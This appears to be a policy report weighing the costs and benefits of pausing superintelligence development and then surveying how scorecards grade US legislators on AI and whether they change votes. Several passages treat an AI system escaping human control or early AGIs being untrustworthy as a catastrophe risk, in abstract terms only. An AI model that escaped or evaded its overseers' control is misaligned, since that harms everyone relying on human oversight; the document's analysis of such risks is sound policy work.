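The simplest way to compare the benefits and harms of delay is to count lives. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Without superintelligence, 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, a year of delay would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. If superintelligence could prevent half of them, a cut of about 0.4 points would be enough.

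This example uses a five-year delay and two sets of assumed numbers. In the worried set, the risk starts at 10%, safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, and superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths. In the sceptical set, the risk starts at 2% and falls by a fiftieth each year, and superintelligence would prevent 80% of deaths. The middle rows change one worried assumption at a time.

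| Assumptions | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Expected lives saved | Deaths from waiting | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 4.1 | 328 million | 155 million | Yes |
| Worried, but risk starts at 2% | 0.8 | 66 million | 155 million | No |
| Worried, but risk shrinks 2% a year | 1.0 | 77 million | 155 million | No |
| Worried, but 80% of deaths preventable | 4.1 | 328 million | 248 million | Yes |
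| Sceptical | 0.2 | 15 million | 248 million | No |

Whether delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how much it reduces the risk. Changing either the starting risk or the speed of safety progress reverses the worried case's verdict in favor of waiting. Changing the medical assumption alone can't, because even if superintelligence prevented every death, 310 million people would die during the wait, slightly fewer than waiting would save. Informed people also disagree far more about the risk than about how many deaths medicine might eventually prevent.

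The pessimistic estimates do not support a permanent ban, because each further year of research removes less risk than the one before, and after about ten years another year of waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

Counting future generations changes the result more than anything in the table. If extinction were a hundred times worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, a five-year delay would be worthwhile even on the sceptical numbers. But a permanent pause would then do far more harm too. Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become permanent, since officials could always find a reason to extend it. On his assumptions, losing superintelligence forever is nearly as bad as extinction, so a 5% chance of that would outweigh the 4.1-point fall in risk.

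The test leaves out income and quality of life, which favour going faster, and disasters short of extinction, which favour delay. It also assumes that everyone capable of building superintelligence waits. If a rival carries on, delay may not reduce the risk at all.

### What people do with the time

If nobody uses the delay to make AI safer, the expected lives saved in the worried case fall from 328 million to roughly zero, while the 155 million deaths from waiting remain. The delay could still help in other ways, such as giving governments time to prepare for unemployment, but it would not make the system less likely to escape control.

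Gan finds that if a developer pauses for a year at the start of the 18-month climb and moves its research computing into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. But if the research produces no new knowledge, a prolonged slowdown can be worse than none. A rule that reserved nearly all computing power for customers and safety work would then raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the developer would spend more months running dangerous systems without knowing how to control them.

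Customers might also lose less from delay than ITIF fears. In one version of Gan's scenario, they lose about half the value of AI services over two years but only 4.1% over five, while the risk falls to 8%. The percentage shrinks because services grow quickly afterwards. But these results depend on assumed numbers, and nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk.

The best time to pause is also disputed. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. During an earlier pause, they would be studying weaker models that may not have the same problems. In Gan's basic scenario, the earliest pause is best because what researchers learn protects every later system. A pause about halfway through becomes better only if safety research grows much more productive and much of the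 early knowledge goes out of date.

Scher and colleagues would stop development before AGI. They doubt that early AGIs would be controllable enough to trust with safety research, and they think developers could pass a dangerous threshold without noticing. These are good reasons to stop early if one expects alignment to be very hard. But stopping early also means slower research, possibly for decades, and so more forgone benefits.

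A law can influence how people use the time gained by a delay. The pause in Sanders's bill ends when the new department has staff and rules, whether or not anyone has made AI safer by then. Congress could instead require companies to spend some of the computing power freed by a pause on safety research and publish the results. This would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can tell training from ordinary use more easily than they can tell safety research from work that makes models more capable.

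## How do scorecards grade legislators on AI?

Anyone who wants Congress to adopt one of these policies has to find out which members already agree and which might be persuaded. American campaigners have long done this with scorecards, which are published ratings of legislators based on their votes, bills or statements on an issue. At least six scorecards on AI are now online for Congress, and they can give very different impressions of the same member.

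### How a traditional scorecard works

A group making a traditional scorecard starts from roll-call votes, in which the clerk records each legislator's choice by name. It picks perhaps ten or twenty of them as key votes, sometimes announcing the choice beforehand, and decides which answer was right each time. Then it works out how often each legislator gave that answer. The New American's *The Freedom Index*, from a magazine linked to the right-wing John Birch Society, uses this formula:

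*score = right votes ÷ votes cast × 100.*

The rule for absences alone can change a score considerably. Suppose a senator casts seven right votes and one wrong vote and misses two others. The magazine's formula gives 88%. Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group, has traditionally counted an absence as a wrong vote, which would lower the score to 70%.

Unions and farmers' groups tracked legislators' votes early in the twentieth century, but they published long tables that were hard to compare. In *More Than a Score*, Charnock (2018) gives much of the credit for scoring each legislator with a single percentage to Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), founded in 1947, and the conservative Americans for Constitutional Action (ACA), founded in 1958.

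A letter grade can look calculated when it is mostly a decision about whom to back. As early as 1938, Labor's Non-Partisan League, a union-backed group, gave an A to members of Congress it supported and a D to those it opposed. The grades only loosely matched the League's own table of votes. Some members got an A after voting the League's way six times out of twelve, while others got a D with as many as seven. The League cared mainly about one vote, on a bill setting minimum wages and maximum hours, and it also considered members' committee posts and how easily they might lose their seats.

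Political scientists have since used ADA and ACA scores to measure how far apart the two parties have moved. Charnock argues from the groups' archives that they meant the scores to drive the parties apart. Both groups directed campaign resources to incumbents they rated highly, but ADA favoured liberal Democrats over liberal Republicans, and ACA came to prefer conservative Republicans. The scores also drew attention to members out of step with their own party, whom the groups wanted to discourage. This is good evidence of what the groups intended, though the parties had plenty of other reasons to move apart. The scores are an awkward precedent for campaigners who need votes from both parties to stop superintelligence.

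### Why the choice of votes matters

In May 1942 the Union for Democratic Action, which later became ADA, published a roll call in *The New Republic* titled "A Congress to Win the War". Many of the votes had little to do with the war, and ten of the House votes came from the previous Congress. The group named 26 representatives and three senators as obstructionists. One was James Van Zandt, a Pennsylvania Republican who had served in both the Atlantic and the Pacific during that session. The group listed him because he had once belonged to the anti-war America First Committee. It left out Vito Marcantonio of New York, who had opposed President Roosevelt's foreign policy during the Nazi-Soviet pact. Charnock thinks the group treated the two differently because Van Zandt was conservative on domestic policy and Marcantonio was liberal.

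A group can distort its scores even if every vote it chooses is relevant. Suppose eleven legislators have positions of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, where 100 is the strongest support for controlling AI. Each vote divides them at some point, and everyone above that point votes the way the group wants. If ten votes divide them at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, every legislator's score matches their real position. The legislator at 30, for example, votes the way the group wants three times out of ten and scores 30%.

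But if all ten votes divide the legislators at 45, each legislator scores either 0 or 100. The two at 40 and 50 nearly agree, but one scores 0 and the other 100. The last column of the table shows a third choice of votes, with two each at 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95.

| Real position | Score if votes divide evenly from 5 to 95 | Score if all divide at 45 | Score if votes divide only from 55 to 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
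| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In 1992, the political scientist James Snyder described the effect in the third column and called it "artificial extremism". Groups tend to leave lopsided votes out of their scorecards, partly because close votes are more important and get more attention. Close votes usually divide a legislature near the middle, so moderates on either side of the line look like extremists.

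*The R2 = .93* (Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues, 1999) compared ADA's scores with those of the American Conservative Union (ACU) from 1971 to 1996 and found a pattern closer to the last column. Both groups distinguished among their friends better than among their opponents. In the House, Republicans averaged 17 on ADA's scale and mostly bunched near the bottom, while Democrats averaged 64 and spread across nearly the whole range. ACU gave House members a 0 1,031 times, but ADA gave the same member a 100 in only 18.5% of those cases. The effect was weaker in ACU's ratings, although its scores for Democrats also clustered most heavily near zero. *The Freedom Index* shows a more extreme version of the pattern, with House averages of 69% for Republicans and 2% for Democrats.

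A scale like this suits a group that wants to reward its best supporters, but it is much less useful for finding possible converts. In the last column, a legislator at 50 who might support a pause gets the same 0 as one who would never consider it.

Despite these differences, ADA and ACU usually agreed about who was liberal and who was conservative. In 1995 ACU scored only one of the 20 Senate votes that ADA used, yet over the whole period the two groups' scores were almost exactly opposite, with a correlation of about −0.93. Most votes in Congress divide members along the same left-right line, so the groups could choose different votes and still place members in much the same order from left to right. AI scorecards may agree less, because a senator can favour data centres, strict export controls and independent audits all at once, and the choice of subject could then greatly change the ranking.

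Scores from different years are also hard to compare. Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder point out in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers* that the scale can shift and stretch when the set of scored votes changes. Herron (2000) warns in *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings* that the way ratings are calculated can make them a poor guide to what legislators want. Both papers offer statistical corrections, but these need a reasonable number of votes.

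### Why there are so few AI votes to count

Congress has held very few votes on AI despite discussing it a great deal. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counts dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Two weeks later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026). Party leaders largely control which bills reach the floor, so most members never get to build a voting record on AI.

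The best-known AI vote took place in the Senate on 1 July 2025. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation into President Trump's budget bill, and the Senate was considering a softer version. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed removing the provision, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

The 99–1 vote is almost useless for a scorecard because it barely distinguishes senators from one another. The number of pairs of legislators who voted differently is the number of ayes multiplied by the number of noes. A 50–50 vote separates 2,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs of senators, or about half, while the 99–1 vote separated 99, or 2%. The House passed the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, by 409 to 2, which separated about 1% of the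 pairs.

The 99 senators also disagreed about the moratorium. Ted Cruz had championed it, but he voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Bernie Sanders had opposed it. A scorecard using this vote would give both men 100%.

*As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes Congress as "essentially unanimous" in defeating the moratorium. That is true of the Senate, but the House had passed the moratorium six weeks earlier, by 215 votes to 214, as part of the budget bill. The House vote is no easier to use in a scorecard, because the bill also covered taxes, health care and much else. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known the AI provision was in it.

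Groups on other issues have found ways to grade legislators when there are few votes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019), a business lobby, used to base its ratings entirely on votes. Votes now count for 80%, cosponsoring bills the Chamber supports and avoiding those it opposes counts for 10%, and cosponsoring bills from the other party counts for the last 10%. Members can therefore get credit for bills that never reach a vote. But if an AI group used this formula with the moratorium as its only key vote, 99 senators would get the same 80 points and could differ only in the other 20.

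A scorecard can also look further back. The *2024 Congressional Innovation Scorecard*, which rates members on intellectual property, covers three Congresses and gives more weight to the latest. Older records would help less with AI, because a statement from 2021 may be weak evidence of what a legislator thinks of today's systems.

### Six ratings of Congress on AI

Most people who rate Congress on AI depend heavily on bills and public statements. In January 2026, Zephaniah Roe used Claude to search the web for every member's statements on AI, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to score them for awareness of AGI, concern about existential risk and focus on competition with China. The project cost a few hundred dollars. Roe found only about 20 members who took AGI seriously in public. Claude found no substantial statement on AI for 151 members.

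Amram launched the AI Risk Record in November, building on Roe's work (*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, 2026). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Amram gives an A or a B to members who take catastrophic risk from AI seriously in their statements. In the Congress that begins in January 2027, 42 senators (42%) and 120 representatives (28%) have one of these grades. The site also tracks members' positions on four safety topics, and Amram plans to update it every week.

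The summer's events probably led more legislators to speak up, but subtracting Roe's count of 20 members from Amram's count of 162 ten months later doesn't measure the increase. Roe counted members who expected AGI, including some who worried only about China building it first, while Amram counts those who take catastrophe seriously. Amram's count also includes newly elected members.

Both projects used an AI model for the first round of grading. Roe checked the quotations in the published analysis and a sample of the scores, and called the scores reasonable but noisy. Amram checked nearly all the senators' grades and changed a few, but checked the House grades less thoroughly.

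Suppose 87 of the 435 House members deserve an A or a B, and a model misjudges one member in ten. It would correctly list about 78 of the 87 but wrongly add about 35 others, for a total of 113. That total is only 30% too high, but nearly a third of the people on the list shouldn't be there. Unchecked AI grades are therefore more useful for estimating support in the House than for deciding which representatives to thank or criticise. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in AI laws, which is another reason to check Claude's output. Roe made checking easier by publishing the quotations and the model's notes for every member.

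Amram compares the AI Risk Record with another recent project, DConAI, which covers a wider range of AI topics and charts support over time. Both collect posts from X. Amram thinks DConAI has had less human review, but Amram made a similar site and so is not a neutral judge. Amram has proposed merging the two projects.

Journalists have made two of the ratings. In mid-2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a news site that covers Washington, sorted 256 members of Congress by whether they were generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15% held the opposite view.

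Newsweek published its AI Policy Scorecard at the end of September. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, reports that the scorecard covers 537 members of Congress, a figure that must include some non-voting delegates. Newsweek used their votes, bills and statements to place them on a scale from sceptic to booster, and concluded that AI does not divide Congress neatly along party lines. This seems to contradict Mathur's finding.

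The difference arises mostly because Newsweek rates each subject separately, while Mathur asked for one overall attitude. On Newsweek's scale, which seems to run from 1 to 5, Republicans average 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. On national security the averages are closer, at 4.4 and 3.9. In Mathur's overall rating, the subjects that divide the parties could outweigh the ones that don't. An overall rating can also hide strong opinions. A member who scores 5 on competition with China and 1 on safety averages 3, the same as a member with no firm view on either.

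The website OpenPolicy AI rates senators by how well they match five AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which include safety, transparency and inclusive growth. Its *All Politicians* gives a score of 100% to both Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican Senate majority leader. The site also reports its confidence in each rating, which is only 66% for Hassan and 60% for Thune. Almost anyone in mainstream politics can support principles this broad, so a perfect score is weak evidence of whether a senator would limit training runs.

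| Rating | What it measures | Evidence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe | Awareness of AGI, concern about existential risk, focus on China | Public statements | Numerical scores |
| AI Risk Record | How seriously members take catastrophic risk | Statements, including posts on X | Letter grades |
| DConAI | Positions on a wide range of AI topics | Includes posts on X | Support over time |
| NOTUS | Overall attitude to AI | Statements and bills | Critical, mixed or positive |
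| Newsweek | Attitudes on several AI subjects | Votes, bills and statements | Sceptic to booster |
| OpenPolicy AI | Agreement with five OECD principles | Votes, bills and statements | Percentage, with a confidence figure |

Only Roe and Amram set out to measure concern about the kind of catastrophe that leads people to oppose superintelligence. The others mostly cover AI in general. For example, Mathur cites a remark about privacy by Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, as an example of the critical view, and OpenPolicy AI gives Wyden 87%. Both ratings are reasonable, but neither would help a campaigner guess how he would vote on a ban on superintelligence.

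### Has anyone graded Congress on a ban?

No campaign group appears to have graded all of Congress on support for a superintelligence ban or tied AI grades to its election endorsements, but several have done something similar.

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, checked the campaign websites of some Senate candidates and of the candidates for president and vice-president. CAIP's *Campaign AI Scorecard* gives a red light to candidates whose websites don't mention AI and urges voters to contact them. This system rewards candidates for taking any position on AI.

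ControlAI publishes the names of legislators who support its campaign. Its *Campaign Statement* for Canada, for example, names senators and MPs who support an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. Such a list is accurate about supporters, because they asked to be on it, but a legislator missing from it may be opposed, undecided or unaware that it exists.

The Center for Humane Technology, another advocacy group, leaves the grading to voters. Its guide to the 2026 elections suggests five questions to ask a candidate and describes three kinds of reply.

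Some political spending groups back candidates because of their record on AI, but they choose candidates individually and don't publish grades for the rest. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that Public First, which supports AI safeguards, planned advertisements for Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican. The article calls him an outspoken advocate of AI safety. Roe put Ricketts among the members who took AGI seriously but worried mainly about losing a race with China. Both descriptions can be fair if "safety" includes keeping advanced technology away from an adversary. But for somebody who wants all countries to stop, the first description counts in Ricketts's favor and the second counts against him.

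A group that wanted to grade Congress on a ban could start with the cosponsors of S. 5493, the bill from Sanders and Casar. The grades would be easy to check but crude. If ten senators had cosponsored the bill, the two senators would have different grades in 900 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or about 18%. The other ninety senators would all get zero, whether they were negotiating a different safety bill or had never mentioned AI.

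### Advocacy, journalism and ratings of bills

Advocacy groups grade legislators against the positions they want them to adopt. A journalist's rating is supposed to describe where legislators stand, so neither end of Newsweek's scale is officially better. That makes journalistic ratings fairer as descriptions, but they still depend on choices that readers may not notice. Mathur, for instance, generally counted anyone who sponsored extra AI safeguards as critical of AI, so a legislator who loved the technology and wanted to make it safe could be grouped with one who wanted to get rid of it.

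Mathur also emailed every member to ask whether their label was right. Ten agreed to an interview and 38 sent statements. The first version listed a dozen more Democrats as critical, until their staff began to object that the word was too simple. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had said he feared AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands". After the email, he sent a statement that also praised "tremendous innovation", and Mathur moved him to the mixed group.

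Asking members to check their labels is good journalism and probably corrected some mistakes, but it also favours those who reply and lets them soften a record they now find inconvenient. NOTUS received only one objection from a Democrat in the positive group, which suggests that Democrats worried more about seeming hostile to AI than about seeming friendly to it.

An expert who judges that a bill would do little to reduce catastrophic risk is rating its text, and its cosponsors may have had other reasons for supporting it. But if a scorecard gives credit for cosponsoring, a mistake in rating the bill carries over into every cosponsor's grade. Bills also change, as the FRONTIER Act did between its June draft and the July version, so a careful scorecard would record which version a member supported and when.

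### One senator under two rubrics

Two scorecards can grade the same legislator very differently, as this example using Cruz's record shows. The first counts only the July 2025 vote and treats a vote to remove the moratorium as correct. The second, for people who want to stop superintelligence, gives 50 points for sponsoring a ban, 30 for working on a law that would let the government block dangerous models, and 20 for warning publicly that humans could lose control of AI. Sanders is included for comparison.

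| | Cruz | Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| First scorecard: voted to remove the moratorium | 100 | 100 |
| Second scorecard: sponsors a ban | 0 | 50 |
| Second scorecard: works on a power to block models | 30 | 30 |
| Second scorecard: warns of losing control | 0 | 20 |
| Second scorecard: total | 30 | 100 |

Even the 30 is debatable, because Cruz's talks with Klobuchar and Thune on his safety bill had stalled by the end of September. A grader who counted only formally introduced bills would give him 0. One who considered biological and nuclear threats as serious as losing control of AI would give him at least 50, because Cruz has said the bill is about catastrophic risks of that kind.

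A third scorecard could grade senators on whether they had protected state AI laws, based on their whole record instead of the final vote. Cruz would fail on the same subject that earned him 100% on the first scorecard. These results could differ without any factual mistake if the scorecards' makers wanted different things from him.

### Credit for words and credit for action

A legislator risks much less by making a statement than by sponsoring a bill or casting a difficult vote. Amram gives an A to Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who has said that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today", and a B to Chuck Schumer, whom Van Hollen is challenging for the leadership of the Senate Democrats. The grades reflect how strongly each has spoken, but they don't show which of them would give a safety bill time on the Senate floor, which may be the most important thing a majority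 leader could do for it.

Rating legislators by their words also favours those who talk most. A member who posts about extinction on X every week leaves plenty of evidence for a scorecard, but one who spends the autumn negotiating the text of an audit rule in private may leave none. Legislators who learn how the grading works could raise their grade with a single sentence, then vote for a federal law that blocks strong state rules and keep the higher grade until someone updates the scorecard.

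Scorecards still have good reason to count statements. Congress has barely voted on AI, and new members have had no chance to vote on it there. A legislator who warns of human extinction in public risks ridicule, and voters and journalists can quote the warning if the legislator later votes the other way. Statements also help campaigners decide which members to approach first, largely regardless of whether those members have acted yet.

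Scorecards can mislead when a grade for awareness looks like a grade for performance. One remedy is to publish the two separately, so a senator might have an A for statements and a C for bills and votes. Another is to require some politically risky action for the top grade, such as sponsoring a binding bill or opposing party leaders on a roll call. That would disadvantage newcomers and members of the minority party, who can't decide what gets a vote, so a fair scorecard would mark them "not yet tested" instead of giving them a low grade.

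## Do scorecards change how legislators vote?

Scorecard ratings seem to change what some legislators do, but the effects are usually small, and they are clearest where a legislator could lose their seat over a bad rating. Little of the evidence comes from Congress, and no study appears to have tested a scorecard that rates legislators on AI.

### How a grade could change a vote

For a scorecard to change a vote, the legislator has to notice the score and expect somebody to use it, such as voters choosing a candidate, donors deciding whom to fund, or a rival looking for material for an advertisement. That expectation also has to outweigh any reasons to vote the other way, such as the legislator's own opinion or a request from party leaders. A legislator who fears that voters might read the scorecard could change a vote even if no voter ever reads it.

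If any of these steps fails, the scorecard has no effect. Suppose that 60% of House members notice a new AI scorecard, 30% of those expect it to affect their careers, and 10% of those are undecided enough to switch. These invented numbers give 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.8% of the House, or about eight members. Eight votes would not change the outcome of most bills, but the House passed the 2025 budget bill, which included a ban on state AI laws, by a single vote.

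Even getting legislators to notice a new scorecard is hard. For *In defense of the lowly scorecard* (2014), Chand, Schreckhise and Parry collected 105,893 ratings that 249 organisations gave US senators over six Congresses, from 1999 to the start of 2011. That is about 176 ratings per Senate seat in each two-year Congress. A senator's staff can't worry about all of them, so a new group has to give them a reason to care about its rating.

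### Why high scores and friendly votes go together

Legislators with high scores vote the group's way, as groups sometimes point out, but they would do so even if the scorecard had no influence, because the group calculated the scores from those votes. Suppose fifty senators always support AI safeguards and fifty always oppose them, entirely out of conviction. A group that scored their votes would give half the Senate 100% and the other half 0%, so scores and votes would match perfectly even though the scorecard had changed nothing. This year's scores would also predict next year's votes without influencing them, because the same convictions determine both.

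It is better to compare votes that a group scores with votes that it doesn't, but groups choose which votes to score. Kisaalita (2020), in *Pick Your Poison*, studied more than thirty years of these choices by Americans for Democratic Action, the American Conservative Union and the National Education Association, a teachers' union, and found that the choices reflected the groups' political motives. If a group tends to score votes on which its allies are already united, its scorecard will seem to have caused that unity.

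The effect of a scorecard is harder to isolate when the group also gives campaign help to legislators it rates highly, as the two groups in Charnock's study did. A legislator might vote with such a group because of the score, because of the help, or because they had always agreed with it.

### Evidence from Congress

Groups can avoid part of this problem by announcing a key vote before it happens. *Scoring the Senate* (Roberts and Bell 2008) found that Senate party leaders generally got the results they wanted on roll-call votes, but that some senators were willing to abandon their party's position when particular groups announced that they would score the vote.

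This is the most direct evidence that scorecards can change votes in Congress. But groups choose which key votes to announce, and they may pick ones on which they know some senators are unhappy with their leaders. They often lobby those senators at the same time. Defections attributed to the announcement could therefore have happened anyway. The finding is nearly twenty years old, and little later research seems to have isolated the effect of announcing a key vote.

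A group could test this by drawing lots to decide which senators to warn, but the Senate is too small for a convincing test on a single vote. If the group warned 50 senators on an issue that split the chamber evenly, luck alone would often produce a gap of 10 percentage points between the warned and unwarned senators. For the group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the warning would have to raise support by about 28 points in the Senate or about 13 points in the House. Adjusting for party would make the test more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect a change of one or two points.

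Without such a test, the next best evidence is how groups and legislators behave. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce scores only votes on which it has formally communicated its position. Club for Growth, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, sends out "Key Vote Alerts" and then counts those votes in its yearly score, according to its *Congressional Economic Scorecards*. Both groups evidently think a warning is useful, since a legislator who learns about a score afterwards can change only later votes.

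Heritage Action, the political partner of the conservative Heritage Foundation, went further by updating its grades in real time and scoring procedural votes that most groups ignored. NOTUS reports that Republicans who defied it in the 2010s could expect a flood of phone calls and, in extreme cases, a primary challenger. Eric Cantor, the House majority leader, lost his 2014 primary to Dave Brat, who had cited Cantor's 52% Heritage Action score as one reason for running. Many other things contributed to Cantor's defeat, but his colleagues almost certainly noticed that a rival had used the score.

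Heritage Action later lost much of this power because Republicans came to care more about Donald Trump's approval. Representative Mike Kelly of Pennsylvania, a Trump ally, saw his score drop from 96% in one Congress to 49% in the next, and said he didn't follow the scores at all. Senator Josh Hawley had a perfect score and was proud of it, but said he had "never changed my vote based on a score". Legislators have a reason to say this, since few want to look as if they take orders. But a Heritage Action spokesperson said that congressional aides still called to ask which votes would count, and that some complained when their boss had missed a chance to raise a score.

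A group also has to be able to carry out its threats. In 1938 Labor's Non-Partisan League publicly opposed about 40 House members, and by one count that Charnock cites, only three of them lost. After that, legislators could reasonably have worried less about getting another D from the League.

The evidence that ordinary press coverage affects Congress is stronger. In 2010 the economists James Snyder and David Strömberg compared House districts that closely matched a local newspaper's market with districts that didn't. Papers wrote less about representatives whose districts matched poorly, and those representatives testified at fewer hearings and voted with their party more often. Publicity can therefore change votes, but a percentage on a campaign group's website brings a legislator far less of it than years of coverage in a paper that many constituents read.

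### Warning letters to state legislators

The closest thing to a scorecard experiment on American legislators concerned their honesty. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) randomly divided 1,169 legislators from nine states into three groups before the November 2012 election. They sent one group three letters about PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation with a branch in each state. The letters warned that a bad rating could damage a legislator's reputation and chances of re-election, and gave examples of politicians whom PolitiFact had caught making ridiculous claims. A second group got letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the third group got no letters.

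During the campaign, PolitiFact or the press challenged the accuracy of 5 of the legislators who had received warnings (1.3%) and 22 of the others (2.8%). The warned group's rate was less than half as high, but the difference amounts to only about six people, since about 11 warned legislators would have been challenged at the higher rate. Nyhan and Reifler also used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. Their main result had a p-value of 0.028, which would double to about 0.056 in a two-sided test, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

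The warned legislators got about as much press coverage as the others, so they don't seem to have kept quiet, though they may have made fewer checkable claims. Some apparently disliked the letters, since only 21% returned the enclosed acknowledgment card, compared with 34% of those who got the neutral version.

The experiment gives some support for warning legislators in advance, but it measured what they said, not how they voted. A politician can easily check a fact before repeating it, while voting against the party can mean losing a committee seat. State legislators are also more likely than members of Congress to open their own mail. If a similar letter about an AI scorecard affected members of Congress at all, it would probably change how they talk about superintelligence before it changed how they vote on it.

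### Scorecards in Uganda

Researchers have tested full scorecards in Uganda, where a nonprofit called the Africa Leadership Institute began grading members of parliament in 2007 on their work in the main chamber, in committees and in their constituencies. The average member attended 23 of 87 sittings, which left plenty of room for improvement.

*Policing Politicians* (Humphreys and Weinstein, 2012) describes a test, run with the institute, of whether local publicity would make members work harder. A lottery picked 147 members, and in December 2007 the institute told them that it would present their grades to their own voters before the 2011 election. It then held workshops in most of their constituencies and handed out simple scorecards in local languages.

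The threat had no detectable effect. The chosen members scored about 5 percentile points lower than the others for work in the chamber, 2 points lower for committees and 1 point higher for constituency service, and all three differences could easily be due to chance. The workshops made them no more or less likely to win re-election. Members who just reached a higher letter grade generally did no better in elections than those who just missed it.

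The institute graded every member and published the results nationally, so the experiment tested only the effect of additional local publicity. Attendance across the whole parliament rose slightly for a short time when the first scorecard came out, but there was no ungraded group for comparison.

Politicians also resisted the workshops, and some sent police to stop them. At about three-quarters of the workshops that went ahead, the member or a representative was there to answer criticism. Voters in these constituencies later guessed their member's performance less accurately than voters elsewhere. The workshops raised the share of people who had heard of the scorecard from 10.6% to 14%. The median winner in 2011 led by 19 percentage points, so most members would have kept their seats even if all the newly informed voters had turned against them.

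Another Ugandan nonprofit, ACODE, had more success with local politicians. *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections* (Grossman and Michelitch, 2018) reports on 408 of them in 20 districts. ACODE graded all of them every year but presented the grades to voters for only a random half, at nearly 700 community meetings in 2013 and 2014, followed by text messages.

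On average, the meetings made almost no difference. An index of the politicians' performance rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. In competitive seats, however, it rose by 0.17, enough to move a politician from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Politicians in those seats also helped with about 2.1 school grant applications each, compared with 1.4 for politicians in similar seats without meetings. The scorecard didn't count grants, so the politicians were probably making a real effort and not just trying to raise their grades.

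The lottery determined who got the meetings but not which seats were competitive, so some other feature of the competitive seats may explain the result. Still, the timing fits the idea that politicians worried about voters. ACODE didn't present the last set of grades at meetings because it decided they came too close to the 2016 election, and there was no clear effect that year.

Both Ugandan schemes rewarded things that nearly everybody approves of, such as turning up, speaking in debates and visiting schools, so a politician could improve a bad grade by working harder. Improving a grade on an AI scorecard may require a legislator to change sides on a disputed law, which is much more to ask.

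### When publicity backfires

Publicity can also make legislators do less. Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran had a Vietnamese online newspaper publicise how randomly chosen National Assembly delegates behaved when questioning ministers. On average, the publicity had no clear effect. But in provinces where more people used the internet, these delegates participated less in the sessions and were less likely to keep their seats.

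Vietnam has only one legal party, and it controls who can stand for election. A delegate known for asking awkward questions may therefore have more to fear from the party than to gain from voters. American legislators face real elections, but some also fear their party leaders or donors more than the general public. If an AI scorecard drew attention to a subject those leaders or donors disliked, these legislators might avoid the subject.

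### What voters make of a rating

Many American voters don't know what the groups that issue ratings stand for. In 2017 David Broockman, Aaron Kaufman and Gabriel Lenz asked 3,178 Americans whether interest groups drawn from 45 of the biggest campaign spenders were liberal or conservative. About 40% of the answers were "don't know". People were only about ten percentage points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal.

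They then showed people real ratings of their own representative in Congress, in two surveys of nearly 4,000 people each. Seeing a relevant rating barely helped people guess how the representative had voted. In the first survey, people who saw no rating guessed right 68% of the time. Accuracy was 0.3 percentage points lower with a relevant rating, which was probably chance. In the second survey, accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

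People still responded to the ratings. They tended to assume that an unfamiliar group agreed with them, so a good rating made them like their representative more, even if the group opposed their views. In the second survey, a good rating raised support by about 0.15 standard deviations compared with a bad one, or roughly a seventh of the usual gap between Democrats and Republicans.

If almost any good rating wins support, legislators have a reason to want one, which is encouraging for campaigners. But legislators can get it from whichever group is easiest to please. A senator who failed a scorecard on superintelligence could advertise a 100% rating from a hypothetical industry group called Citizens for Better AI, and voters who wanted a pause might be impressed. An opponent could point out who was behind the rating, and there is some evidence that voters interpret ratings better when somebody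 explains the group's position.

Voters don't necessarily act on information even when they understand it. In Uganda, people who saw their member's scorecard during a 2008 interview often changed their opinion immediately, but Humphreys and Weinstein found no sign of this change in how those people said they had voted in 2011.

A larger project had a similarly discouraging result. Thad Dunning and colleagues coordinated seven trials in six countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Uganda, designed to give voters non-partisan information about politicians shortly before an election. The researchers agreed how to combine the results before seeing any of them. The Indian trial was never completed, and the other six together produced no evidence that the information changed how people voted.

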